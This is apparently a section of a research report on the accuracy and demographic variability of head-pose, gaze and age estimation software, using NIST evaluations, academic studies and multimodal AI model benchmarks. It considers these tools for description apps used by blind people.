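Researchers usually report results on two collections. AFLW2000 consists of 2,000 varied photos from Flickr. BIWI has about 15,000 video frames of 20 people who turned their heads in front of a depth camera. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE), in degrees, that the developers of the two networks published:

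| Network | Test set | Yaw | Pitch | Roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopenet (2018) | AFLW2000 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Hopenet (2018) | BIWI | 4.8 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 6DRepNet (2022) | AFLW2000 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 6DRepNet (2022) | BIWI | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Both networks were trained on 300W-LP, whose labels come from fitting a 3D face model to each photo. AFLW2000's labels come from the same kind of fit, so a network that reproduces the fitting program's mistakes appears more accurate on AFLW2000 than it is, as an age estimator can on UTKFace. BIWI's labels come from depth measurements and don't have this problem, but its 20 people sat indoors, close to the camera.

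Companies have had the same difficulty. Idemia scientist Gentric (2021) explained in a presentation that the company's yaw and pitch estimators had learned from 3D fits. Idemia couldn't test the estimators directly because it didn't have the true angles.

The error also depends on the photos. In *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition*, Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023) give Hopenet's yaw error as 8.26 degrees on AFLW, the larger collection from which AFLW2000 comes. They needed only a rough direction, so they sorted the faces into five classes from frontal to profile, spaced 22.5 degrees apart.

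### NIST's tests with known angles

NIST tests head pose because a passport photo has to show the person facing the camera. For *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, Yang, Grother and colleagues (2023) ran eight algorithms from six developers on images that NIST keeps secret. One yaw test used 6,267 images in which the person stayed still and the camera angle varied. Another used 11,338 images in which the person turned their head to look at a target. For pitch, the camera moved up and down. For roll, NIST rotated 12,000 police photos by up to 30 degrees.

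The table gives each algorithm's median absolute error in degrees, so half of its errors were larger than the figure shown. NIST's tables abbreviate this as "MAE", which normally stands for mean absolute error. Neurotechnology's two entries had identical results and share a row.

| Algorithm | Yaw, camera moved | Yaw, head turned | Pitch | Roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| digidata-001 | 8.6 | 15.9 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
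| frpkauai-000 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 12.3 | 1.3 |
| igd-001 | 8.7 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| neurotechnology-002 and 003 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| rankone-005 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| secunet-001 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| secunet-002 | 4.5 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

Roll is easy to estimate because the slope of the line between the eyes is visible in the picture. Pitch is harder, partly because, as Yang and colleagues note, nobody has defined a level head as clearly for pitch as for yaw and roll. Pitch also gave trouble to NIST, whose recorded angles for another pitch test contained a systematic offset, so the table leaves that test out. NIST corrected the offset in March 2024, according to the update log on its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* page.

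Secunet's first algorithm had the lowest yaw error when the camera moved, at 2.9 degrees, but its error was 8.3 degrees when people turned their heads. Eye movement may explain some of this, because people often turn their heads only part of the way towards a target and move their eyes for the rest. If the recorded angle was really the target's, it would overstate the turn of the head, and part of the measured error would come from the label, not the algorithm. But Fraunhofer IGD's algorithm did better when people turned their heads than when the camera moved, so eye movement can't be the whole explanation.

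The medians also leave out the faces for which an algorithm returned no angle. In the test with the moving camera, one algorithm gave no estimate for 5,676 of the 6,267 images. Another skipped 72 images at the smallest angle, 808 at the middle one and 2,069 at the largest. The age estimators in NIST's other evaluation hardly ever skipped a face. An app built on such a pose algorithm might not describe people in profile, and its user could conclude that no one was there.

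Some algorithms returned angles with the wrong sign, which swapped left and right. NIST noticed because it knew the true angles, and it asked the developers to reverse the sign in their next submission. A user who hears "facing left" doesn't know the true angle, so they can't detect the error this way.

These results are from October 2023, and NIST has since tested many newer algorithms. One of them, from the German company Secunet, now estimates head pose in OFIQ, the free reference software for an international standard on face image quality (Yang, 2025, *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*).

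### From degrees to "facing you"

Suppose an app says "facing you" when the estimated yaw is less than 15 degrees to either side, and "turned away" otherwise. Suppose also that its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. If a person's true yaw is 10 degrees, the app should say "facing you". It will get this wrong whenever the error pushes the estimate past 15 degrees on one side or, very rarely, past 15 degrees on the other:

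P(wrong) = P(error > 5) + P(error < −25)

With a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the probability is 16%. With a standard deviation of 8, it is 27%.

| True yaw | Correct description | Wrong, standard deviation 5 | Wrong, standard deviation 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | facing you | 0.3% | 6% |
| 10° | facing you | 16% | 27% |
| 20° | turned away | 16% | 27% |
| 30° | turned away | 0.1% | 3% |

Both standard deviations are realistic. If errors follow a bell curve, the MAE is about 0.8 times the standard deviation and the median absolute error about 0.67 times. A standard deviation of 5 degrees therefore gives an MAE of 4.0 degrees, slightly worse than 6DRepNet's yaw error on the standard test sets. A standard deviation of 8 degrees gives a median absolute error of 5.4 degrees, close to the best result in NIST's test with turned heads. Real errors probably include more large misses than a bell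 curve has, so the figures for 0 and 30 degrees may be too optimistic.

The example also shows how a small difference in error between groups can lead to a large difference in how often the app describes them wrongly. If the standard deviation were 5 degrees for one group of people and 8 for another, their MAEs would be 4.0 and 6.4 degrees, a gap of 2.4 degrees. Among people whose true yaw is 10 degrees, the app would then wrongly describe 16% of the first group as turned away, and 27% of the second.

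The 15-degree limit is a choice, and other uses call for stricter ones. A presentation by Grother, one of NIST's testers, gives five degrees of yaw as the range within which face recognition should work. Idemia's limit for identity photos was 10.3 degrees. Gentric reported that this rejected 0.1% of existing document photos but 6.2% of photos from live capture systems, where people tend to face the camera less directly. A limit for conversation probably has to be wider than either, because people rarely hold their heads that straight when talking to someone.

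### How little is known about groups

To measure whether head pose error differs between groups, testers would need photos of many people from each group, taken at known angles. BIWI has known angles but shows only 20 people, six of them women. AFLW2000 is more varied, but its labels come from software that might work less well for some groups.

*Report of the Ad Hoc Group on Demographic Variability* (Busch, Doersch and colleagues, 2024) includes NIST's results for OFIQ by sex and region of birth. The results cover six image measures, such as how open the eyes are and whether the photo is too dark, but not head pose. Even if head pose had been included, the photos could have shown little about turned heads, because nearly everyone was facing the camera.

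Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) came closest to directly testing whether head pose is equally accurate for everyone, in *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*. They ran all of OFIQ's measures, including head pose, on four collections of photos and compared the results by skin tone, age and gender. Only two measures, both related to brightness and contrast, differed clearly between groups, and only by skin tone.

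That is mildly reassuring for people who face the camera. If two groups held their heads in the same way and the software was much less precise for one of them, its outputs for that group should be more spread out. But Kabbani and colleagues had no true angles, so they compared outputs rather than errors. Two groups can have the same spread even if the software overestimates small turns in one and underestimates large turns in the other. The samples were also uneven. One of the three collections with skin tone labels includes only 19 people, and software supplied some of the age and gender labels.

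In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) examined whether women's photos contained more tilted heads than men's, which could happen if photographers set the camera for men's average height. They used Amazon's and Microsoft's services to estimate pitch in four sets of photos and found similar distributions for men and women. However, they had no true angles to check the estimates against, and such a comparison can mislead.

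But the two services often disagreed. In a set of Asian faces from the web, Amazon's service put 17% of both the men's and the women's photos within five degrees of level. Microsoft's put 36% of the men's and 29% of the women's in that range. The services must have disagreed about at least 8,000 of the men's photos, and a tester would see a difference between the sexes only with Microsoft's. Albiero and colleagues looked at some of the images and judged Microsoft's estimates more accurate, but they couldn't measure either service's error.

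### Indirect evidence from gaze

Gaze estimation has better evidence. It is a different task, but its networks resemble those for head pose, and a network that receives the whole face can use the direction of the head as a clue. Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, trained five networks on Gaze360, a collection of people looking in known directions. They added ethnicity and gender labels themselves, using the FairFace classifier and a human checker. The table gives the average error in degrees under the study's own ethnic labels:

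| Network | Caucasian | Asian | Afro-American |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.7 |
| MCGaze | 10.3 | 11.3 | 11.7 |
| L2CS-Net | 10.4 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| PureGaze | 10.7 | 11.1 | 12.3 |
| GazeTR | 10.2 | 11.4 | 11.7 |

The order of the groups is the same in every row, and the gap between the first and last columns is 0.8 to 1.5 degrees. Errors were 0.2 to 0.8 degrees larger for men than for women.

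Akgül and colleagues then tested the same networks on GazeCapture, a collection of people using phones and tablets. Errors rose sharply, as did some of the gaps between groups. Four of the five networks again did worse on Afro-American faces. CrossGaze, for example, had an error of 21.2 degrees for Afro-American faces and 16.8 for Caucasian ones. The exception was MCGaze, which had errors of around 40 degrees and was useless for either group. The differences between men and women were mostly small and didn't consistently favour either sex.

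The study describes nearly all the ethnic gaps as statistically significant, but its tests treat every video frame as a separate observation, even though Gaze360's nearly 200,000 labelled frames come from at most 715 people. As with FHIBE's repeat photos, the tests therefore understate the uncertainty, especially for Afro-American faces, which make up only 12,950 of the frames. The agreement between five networks doesn't remove this doubt, because they all had the same training subjects and the same test subjects.

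The most obvious possible cause is the shortage of Afro-American faces in the training data, and Akgül and colleagues tried three standard remedies. Oversampling copies images from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. Resampling picks images from those groups more often during training. Loss reweighting makes errors on those groups count for more.

None of the three worked reliably. With five networks, two collections, four pairs of groups and four measures of fairness, each remedy had 160 chances to improve a result. Resampling and loss reweighting each did so 77 times and oversampling 68 times. (Some of the other results stayed the same instead of getting worse.)

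Resampling helped PureGaze most, cutting the gap in its error between Caucasian and Afro-American faces on Gaze360 from 1.5 degrees to 0.7. About a third of that reduction came from larger errors on Caucasian faces. Oversampling widened the same gap for CrossGaze from 0.8 degrees to 1.5. Loss reweighting brought MCGaze's errors for Asian and Caucasian faces to within 0.2 degrees of each other, but only by raising both from about 11 degrees to about 18.

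Akgül and colleagues suggest that the number of images may not be the main problem. If poor lighting or low contrast makes the eyes harder to see in one group's images, copying those images adds no detail. A group may also appear mostly in certain places or lighting, and rebalancing the groups doesn't remove that link.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to head pose. Gaze estimation depends heavily on contrast around the iris, but a head's direction also shows in the outline of the face and the position of the nose, so head pose might have smaller gaps in accuracy. The results are a good reason to test head-pose networks in the same way, but they are not an estimate of what such a test would find.

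### Older faces and the models behind the labels

Many of the labels used to train head-pose networks come from 3D face models, so a model that fits some people badly could pass its errors on to the networks. In *Discovering Geometric Biases in 3D Face Reconstruction*, Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2026) examined the two most widely used models: the Basel Face Model, built from scans of 200 people, and FLAME, built from 3,800 scans. They took detailed 3D scans of 100 other people and calculated the closest face each model could form.

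They then compared the curvature of the two surfaces at each point, which reflects folds, creases and sagging skin. The face models smooth out these features, and the older the person, the worse the match. In the cheeks, the correlation between age and error was 0.77 for the Basel model and 0.82 for FLAME, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Five programs that reconstruct a face from a single photo showed a similar pattern, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.80.

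A missing crease in the cheek probably matters little for head pose, because a fit finds the head's direction from the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, and the crease barely affects those. Shilova and colleagues found no significant age bias when they used the standard measure, the distance between the two surfaces, which is closer to what a pose fit depends on. Labels for older people might still be worse, for instance if sagging skin shifts the landmarks along the jaw, but the study doesn't show this.

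The study's results for noses may be more relevant. Errors for African and Asian participants were concentrated in one or two patterns, while errors for Caucasian participants were spread over many. In one pattern, the Basel model made the tip of the nose rounder and drew it upwards. A fit relies heavily on the nose to find yaw and pitch, so a consistent error in its shape could tilt or turn the estimated head by a few degrees. However, the study didn't measure pose. It also included very few African and Asian participants, and Shilova and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

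### Head coverings, hair and posture

There is just as little evidence on head coverings. The quality standard behind NIST's tests includes a check for them, but a presentation by Yang (2023) lists no NIST test for that check. A headscarf hides the ears, hairline and often the edge of the jaw, while a face veil leaves little more than the eyes visible. Long hair can cover one side of the jaw and make the face look turned. Methods that estimate pose by fitting landmarks along the jaw would probably lose the most accuracy, but none of these studies measured the effect.

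An accurate angle can still produce a misleading description of someone whose disability affects their posture. Cervical dystonia, which makes the neck muscles contract involuntarily, can keep a person's head turned to one side. An app might correctly measure a yaw of 25 degrees and describe the person as "turned away" while they are talking to the user.

Height has a similar effect on pitch. Suppose a wheelchair user is looking straight ahead, one metre from a standing user whose camera is 40 centimetres above the wheelchair user's eyes. The camera sees the wheelchair user's face from about 22 degrees above. An app that checks only yaw would still describe them as "facing you", but one that also limits pitch to 15 degrees would usually describe them as turned away. Children would get the same wrong description.

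## How do lighting, angle and camera change the errors?

Worse pictures usually lead to larger age errors, but how much larger depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms do almost as well on hurried webcam pictures as on carefully lit portraits, while others overestimate the ages of several times as many teenagers in the webcam pictures. Most of the evidence concerns age estimation, because NIST has good and bad photographs of the same people.

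### From the office to the border

The border photographs are hurried webcam pictures, unlike the carefully lit immigration-office portraits. The head may be turned or tilted by up to 45 degrees, and a bright background can leave the face too dark. The faces are small, averaging 38 pixels between the eyes. Face recognition, a different task, typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels, according to forensic guidance quoted in *Peepers & Pixels* (2025).

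The table gives the share of 14- to 17-year-olds whom seven of the 33 algorithms judged to be 25 or older, from the results of Hanaoka and colleagues:

| Algorithm | Girls, office | Girls, border | Boys, office | Boys, border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jumio-000 | 8.8% | 42.9% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| yoti-003 | 5.6% | 19.7% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| incode-000 | 3.3% | 17.7% | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| youverse-000 | 5.1% | 14.3% | 2.6% | 24.8% |
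| regula-000 | 1.2% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| idemia-001 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| unissey-001 | 12.7% | 10.6% | 10.7% | 8.0% |

The error rate for girls was higher on border photographs than on office portraits with 26 of the 33 algorithms, and the rate for boys was higher with 28. Jumio's algorithm returned no estimate for about one in 20 border photographs, so its 42.9% may leave out some of the hardest faces. For girls, Yoti's algorithm made this error less often than Unissey's on office portraits but nearly twice as often on border photographs.

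Ondato's first algorithm tends to give lower ages on border photographs than on office ones, which helps with teenagers but makes the estimates for many older women much worse. It judged 7.3% of the girls to be 25 or older in the office photographs and 6.0% in the border ones, but its MAE for women aged 51 to 80 rose from 4.1 to 8.9 years. The lower rate for girls therefore doesn't mean that the algorithm copes well with bad pictures.

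Across all 33 algorithms, the median MAE, in years, rose in every adult group:

| Photographs | Women 18–30 | Men 18–30 | Women 31–50 | Men 31–50 | Women 51–80 | Men 51–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Border | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

The increase is less than half a year for young adults and more than a year for people over 50. Fine wrinkles are probably among the first details lost in a small, dark image of a face, which would reduce accuracy most for older people, but NIST hasn't tested this explanation.

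### The same people, photographed twice

The two collections contain different mixes of people, so part of the change could come from the faces and not the cameras. To deal with this, Hanaoka and colleagues picked out people aged 14 to 36 who appear in both collections, with the two photographs taken no more than two years apart. For each person they calculated

change = (border estimate − age at the border) − (office estimate − age at the office)

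They describe a positive change as a larger error, but the formula keeps the sign of each error, so a positive change means only that the software estimated a higher age at the border than in the office. If the software underestimated a woman's age by three years in the office and by one year at the border, the change is +2, although the border estimate is more accurate.

The median change ranges from +4.9 years, for Dermalog's newer algorithm on West African men, to −3.4 years, for Ondato's newer algorithm on East Asian and South-East Asian women. The right correction for a poor picture therefore depends on the algorithm and on who is in the picture, so a developer can't subtract a standard number of years every time.

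These results don't show how much of the change comes from blur, exposure, head angle or small faces, because the border photographs combine all of them and NIST didn't analyse them separately. Glasses, which appear only in the border set, may also contribute. NIST's software also gives each algorithm a label for the type of picture, "wild" for border photographs, and an algorithm could be using that label to adjust its estimate. *FATE*, a presentation of the evaluation (Hanaoka, 2025), lists reduced-quality photographs among the subjects that still need work.

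NIST has since begun to look at face size by itself. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reported in January 2026 that NIST now groups errors on arrest photographs by the number of pixels between the eyes. The one result it quotes is from Yoti's chief executive, who said the company's newest algorithm had an MAE of 1.71 years for white men aged 18 to 30 with 120 to 199 pixels between their eyes. He considers these photographs the closest match in NIST's collections to a phone selfie.

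That may be true, and it would explain why companies that check ages through selfies report such small errors. Biometric Update's *New ACCS evaluation of Yoti age estimation shows shows further accuracy gain* gives an MAE of 1.05 years for 18-year-olds, measured by a British certification body on Yoti's September 2024 model. An algorithm Yoti sent to NIST that month had an MAE of 2.5 years on arrest photographs and 4.4 on border photographs, for people aged 18 to 24. The age ranges differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the article attributes the difference in error to the use of mobile phone pictures. A blind user's picture of a stranger also comes from a phone, but it isn't a selfie, and the stranger may be several metres away.

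### One face, many ages

Estimates also vary when the person, the camera and the distance stay the same. One of the NIST researchers, Patrick Grother, filmed himself on an Android phone for 60 seconds, and Hanaoka and colleagues ran the first six algorithms on all 1,688 frames. The estimates varied considerably even when he hardly moved, and more when he talked, smiled or frowned. They tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses than after he took them off. An app that analyses a single frame could therefore give him a different age depending on which frame it captured.

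Photographs of one man show little about how glasses affect age estimates in general, so NIST also compared border photographs of 9,181 people aged 14 to 36, each with and without glasses. Dermalog's and Incode's first algorithms overestimated age more with glasses for both sexes, and Yoti's did so only for women. ROC's first algorithm overestimated age more without glasses. Neurotechnology's and Unissey's first algorithms substantially underestimated the ages of people wearing glasses. Software identified who was wearing glasses, so a few of the pairs may be wrong, but that can't explain why the effect changes direction between products.

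Age estimates show the same instability across years of daily self-portraits by Noah Kalina, whose age the first six algorithms overestimated by about five years. A perfect estimator would add 1/365 of a year each day, but across the 33 algorithms the average difference between consecutive days ranged from 0.95 to 3.1 years, with a median of 1.6. Kalina used the same pose every time and, from 2009 to 2015, the same model of camera. The remaining differences were in his hair, his clothes, the light in the room and electronic noise in the camera, none of which should affect his estimated age.

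The algorithm whose age estimates changed least from day to day, by 0.95 years, was also the least accurate, with an MAE of 10.8 years. A user who photographed Kalina on several days and heard nearly the same age each time might reasonably trust the app more, even though that age could be off by about a decade.

To measure the momentary variation in more people, NIST has added 30-second videos of 482 people who look at the camera and do nothing in particular. It averages each person's age estimates over the whole video, then calculates how far the single-frame estimates are from the result, on average. This measure doesn't require birth dates, but it can't detect a lasting offset like the one in Kalina's results, because an algorithm that overestimated someone's age by 12 years in every frame would show zero variation.

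### What a turned head does to an age

For head turn, NIST uses 29 close-up videos, each of a different person who looks ahead, turns right, returns to the front and then turns left. The largest turn is between 30 and 60 degrees, depending on the person. One of the better head-pose algorithms estimates the yaw in each frame, so any errors it makes affect the result.

Hanaoka and colleagues first average a person's age estimates over the frames in which the head is within about six degrees of straight ahead. They then fit a line to the differences between the other estimates and this frontal average:

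|estimate in the frame − frontal average| = *u* × sin|yaw| + remainder

The number *u* is the algorithm's sensitivity to head turn, in years. Because the sine of 90 degrees is 1, *u* is the change the line predicts for a full profile. This prediction is an extrapolation, since the videos rarely go beyond 60 degrees. If *u* were 6, the estimate would change by about 3 years at a yaw of 30 degrees and by 5.2 years at 60.

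The formula measures how much the estimate changes, which can differ from how much worse it gets. If the frontal estimate is five years too high and turning the head lowers it by three, *u* counts three years of sensitivity even though the error has shrunk. Because the formula takes the absolute value, it also doesn't show whether people look older or younger from the side.

If NIST fits the line exactly as the formula is written, with no constant term, some of the apparent sensitivity to head turn would be ordinary variation between frames. Suppose an algorithm isn't affected by head turn, but its estimates differ from the frontal average by one year in every frame. The line has to pass through zero at a yaw of zero, so it can only fit those one-year differences by sloping upwards. With yaws spread evenly between 0 and 60 degrees, *u* comes out at about 1.6 years.

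With 29 people, the test is also too small to compare men with women or one ethnic group with another. It covers only yaw, but a phone held at chest height photographs most standing adults from below. If the phone is 45 centimetres below the eyes of someone a metre away, the camera looks up at their face by about 24 degrees.

### When a blind person holds the camera

None of NIST's collections contains photographs taken by blind people or by smart glasses. A sighted person or a fixed routine aimed the camera in every case. Simple geometry can still show how pictures from blind users or smart glasses are likely to differ from NIST's.

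An adult's pupils are about 63 millimetres apart. For a camera that produces an image *W* pixels wide and covers a horizontal angle θ, the number of pixels between the eyes of someone facing it from *d* metres away is

pixels between the eyes = 0.063 × *W* / (2*d* × tan(θ/2))

The table applies this to a phone camera that covers 65 degrees with 4,000 pixels, the same picture after an app shrinks it to 1,000 pixels to send it faster, and a wide-angle camera on glasses that covers 100 degrees with 3,000 pixels. These values are plausible but are not the specifications of particular products.

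| Distance | Phone, full size | Phone, shrunk | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 198 | 49 | 79 |
| 2 m | 99 | 25 | 40 |
| 3 m | 66 | 16 | 26 |
| 5 m | 40 | 10 | 16 |

At two metres, a face photographed by the glasses is about as large as those in NIST's border photographs. A face is a little over twice as wide as the distance between its pupils, so at three metres it falls just below the 62-pixel width that OpenVINO's small network requires. In the shrunken phone picture, a face has to be within 1.3 metres to be as large as those in the border photographs. Turning the head to a yaw of 45 degrees also reduces the distance between the eyes in the picture by about 30%. So a stranger's face may be large enough for a good estimate across a table but often won't be across a room, and an app that shrinks pictures before analysing them loses much of the benefit of a good camera.

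Blur also gets worse with distance. If the user's hand or head turns slowly, at 10 degrees per second, and the camera needs 1/30 of a second in a dim room, the picture smears by a third of a degree. At one metre the eyes are 3.6 degrees apart, so the smear covers about 9% of the distance between them. At three metres it covers 28%, probably enough to erase most wrinkles. Glasses on a walking user move with every step, as Lee, Sato and colleagues' work with head-worn cameras illustrates.

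A sighted photographer would retake a picture that was blurred or showed half a face at the edge of the frame, but a blind user can't check the screen. If too much of the face is cut off, the detector may miss the person altogether. NIST also removed border photographs in which software found more than one face, but a picture taken in a café may well contain several, and the user then won't know whose age the app has announced.

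The border results are the nearest measured comparison for such pictures, and probably an optimistic one.

### Do bad pictures widen the gaps between groups?

The conditions of a photograph sometimes affect how much errors differ between girls and boys. For 21 of the 33 algorithms, the gap between the shares of teenage girls and boys judged to be 25 or older was wider in the border photographs than in the office ones. It was narrower for 11 and unchanged for one. Youverse's algorithm had a higher rate for girls in the office photographs but a much higher rate for boys in the border photographs.

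For regions of birth, the paired photographs provide better evidence, since they show the same people under both conditions. The table gives the median change in years, with a plus sign where people looked older to the software at the border:

| Algorithm | West African women | East European women | East Asian women | West African men | East European men | East Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
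| dermalog-001 | +4.6 | +0.7 | +2.7 | +4.5 | +2.8 | +2.7 |
| incode-000 | +3.5 | +2.8 | −0.3 | +3.5 | +2.9 | 0.0 |
| idemia-001 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| ondato-000 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −2.9 | −1.0 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| yoti-003 | −1.0 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.9 |

Changing the camera moves Incode's estimates for West African and East Asian women 3.8 years apart. Whether such a shift widens the gap in error between two groups depends on their errors before the change. In the office photographs, Dermalog's older algorithm overestimated the ages of 17-year-old women by 5.4 years for East Europeans and 2.2 years for West Africans. Adding the changes in the table gives rough overestimates of 6.1 and 6.8 years. The gap shrinks from about three years to less than one, but only because the error for West African women triples.

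Underexposure of dark skin is an obvious suspect. Suppose a traveller stands in front of a window, and the camera sets its exposure so that the window reaches the top of a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Light skin might then register at 40 and dark skin at 10. A crease that reflects 10% less light than the skin around it lowers the first value by 4 and the second by only 1. If electronic noise shifts every value by 2 or so, the crease is still visible on the light face but not on the dark one. Brightening the picture afterwards amplifies the noise along with the crease. (Cameras don't store brightness on such a simple scale, but detail lost in noise stays lost.)

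This mechanism is real, and Kabbani and colleagues' finding that brightness and contrast scores differ by skin tone fits it. But NIST's results don't show that it causes the age errors. If dark skin were the main problem and made the software estimate higher ages, West African men should show a larger upward change than East European men. West African men show the larger change in 15 of the 33 algorithms, East European men show it in 17, and the two groups are equal in one.

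The difference between East Africans and East Asians is more consistent. The border photographs raised the estimates for East African women relative to East Asian women in 30 of the 33 algorithms, and did the same for men in 30. Skin tone, face shape, the training data or different lighting at the airports where people from each region tend to arrive could all contribute. The medians also don't show whether poor exposure makes the estimates for one group more scattered. To find out how much lighting matters, testers would have to photograph the same people at several light levels and change nothing else.

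A photo's quality score can depend on the demographic group of the person in it. *Face Quality Estimation and Its Correlation to Demographic and Non-Demographic Bias* (Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues, 2020) examined four programs that score how useful a photo is for face recognition. In a collection taken under controlled conditions, the recognition network FaceNet failed to match two photos of the same person 11% of the time for White faces, 31% for Black faces and 34% for Asian faces. The quality programs gave lower scores to the groups for which recognition was less accurate. A low score may therefore reflect a weakness in the software rather than a fault in the picture. A description app that rejected low-scoring photos could end up describing Black and Asian people less often, even in good light.

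## Do general-purpose AI models make the same mistakes?

Multimodal models share some weaknesses with dedicated estimators, such as larger age errors for old people and small children. They also make errors of their own, such as giving a celebrity's age from memory instead of estimating it from the image, or guessing someone's gender from their job. The best models now estimate age more accurately than nearly all the dedicated estimators that anyone can download. There is much less evidence on how their errors differ by sex or ethnicity.

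### What changes without separate estimators

Multimodal models write free text, so testers usually ask them for a single whole number or a choice from a list. This makes scoring possible, but it also removes much of the vagueness and many of the refusals that an app's user might hear.

A developer can ask the model to add a confidence score, but the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. If the developer runs the model on their own machines, they can also read the probability it assigned to a word such as "woman".

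General-purpose models also describe head direction differently. A model asked "is she facing me?" can answer yes or no without producing an angle, so a tester cannot measure its error in degrees. The app's code also doesn't define "left", so the model could mean the left of the picture in one answer and the person's own left in the next. The test results below cover only age and gender.

### What users of Be My AI noticed

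In *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people who used Be My AI, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Their questions included how accurately and appropriately the app described people. Ten participants were blind and four had low vision. Ten were women, and most participants were between 35 and 40. Some used the app several times a day and one used it once a week.

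The researchers also collected 50 of the app's descriptions. Four participants supplied 22 of them. Most of the other participants had none available or didn't want to share them, in some cases because the photos showed their faces. The other 28 descriptions came from posts on X, Facebook, Reddit and blogs between September 2023 and March 2024.

Nine participants commented on how the app described people. Some valued the detail. One woman learned from the app that a friend was East Asian, and said a blind person doesn't always find this out. But eight had found descriptions inaccurate or tactless, particularly about gender and age.

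Three of them reported gender errors. In one case, a ponytail was out of sight, so the app treated the person's hair as short and got their gender wrong. In another, it called a short-haired woman "a person". Xie and colleagues count this as an inaccuracy, although the app had only left her gender unspecified.

The two complaints about age were milder. The app overestimated the age of one participant's daughter by a year, less than the best algorithm's average error in NIST's tests. The other participant objected when the app called someone "an old woman" because of her grey hair, and would have preferred "a woman with grey hair".

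When participants doubted a description, they compared it with what they remembered or could hear, used their own judgement, or asked a sighted person. Eleven also used the app's "ask more" function to get details the first description had left out, including people's expressions and clothes.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the app relied on stereotyped cues such as hair length. The examples fit that explanation, but there are few of them, and the researchers recruited participants through existing contacts and referrals. The study therefore can't show how often the app was wrong. Users can also report only the errors they discover, and errors about a stranger are much harder for them to discover than errors about their own daughter.

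### Age estimates from the same photos

For *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,100 images to 12 multimodal models and 22 dedicated estimators. The images came from eight collections, and the researchers asked every multimodal model for a single whole number. They ran the multimodal models in February 2026. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE), in years, for eight of the 34 on four of the collections, and the average over all eight collections:

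| Estimator | Kind | UTKFace | MORPH (mugshots) | AFAD (Asian faces) | FG-NET (family photos) | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | multimodal | 4.6 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | multimodal | 4.9 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | multimodal | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | multimodal | 5.1 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | multimodal | 5.5 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
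| MiVOLO | dedicated | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Mivialab-Age | dedicated | 11.1 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| DEX | dedicated | 9.2 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 7.2 |

The multimodal models took 12 of the top 13 places. The exception was MiVOLO, a dedicated estimator in third place, which uses the person's body as well as their face. This suggests part of the multimodal models' advantage comes from using more than a cropped face. The average error was 5.7 years for the multimodal models and 9.9 for the dedicated estimators, or 8.7 excluding four dedicated estimators that only output broad age bands.

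The test doesn't show that multimodal models beat the best dedicated software, because the only dedicated estimators it included were ones that anyone can download. Regula's algorithm, which had an error of 2.6 years on NIST's visa photographs, wasn't among them. On MORPH, the collection most like NIST's arrest photographs, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and MiVOLO performed almost equally well, and DEX, a method from 2015, beat both Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast. NIST runs developers' code on its own machines, so a company that offers its model only over the internet can't easily enter NIST's test.

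Multimodal models are also slower. Ren and colleagues put the usual response time at one to five seconds, compared with 10 to 50 milliseconds for a dedicated estimator. A passer-by may be gone before the user hears the description.

The researchers measured how often each system judged people under 18 to be 18 or older. The rates were 16 to 29% for the multimodal models, 21% for MiVOLO, 61% for DEX and 99% for DeepFace. The percentages imply that there were only about 104 minors, so Gemini 3 Flash Preview's rate of 19% has a confidence interval of roughly 13 to 28%. Its small lead over MiVOLO could easily be due to chance.

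### Errors by age, sex and ethnicity

Ren and colleagues break down errors by age but not by sex or ethnicity. The best multimodal models had a mean absolute error below three years for people aged 20 to 34, four to six years for those aged 35 to 64, and five to ten years for people over 65 and children under five. Dedicated age estimators also generally do best on young adults.

Eleven of the 12 multimodal models had a larger error on AFAD, a collection of Asian faces, than their own average over the eight collections, while MiVOLO and Mivialab-Age had a smaller one. This might mean multimodal models are worse at estimating the ages of Asian people. But AFAD also differs from the other collections in its photos, labels and mix of ages, and the test used only 100 images from it.

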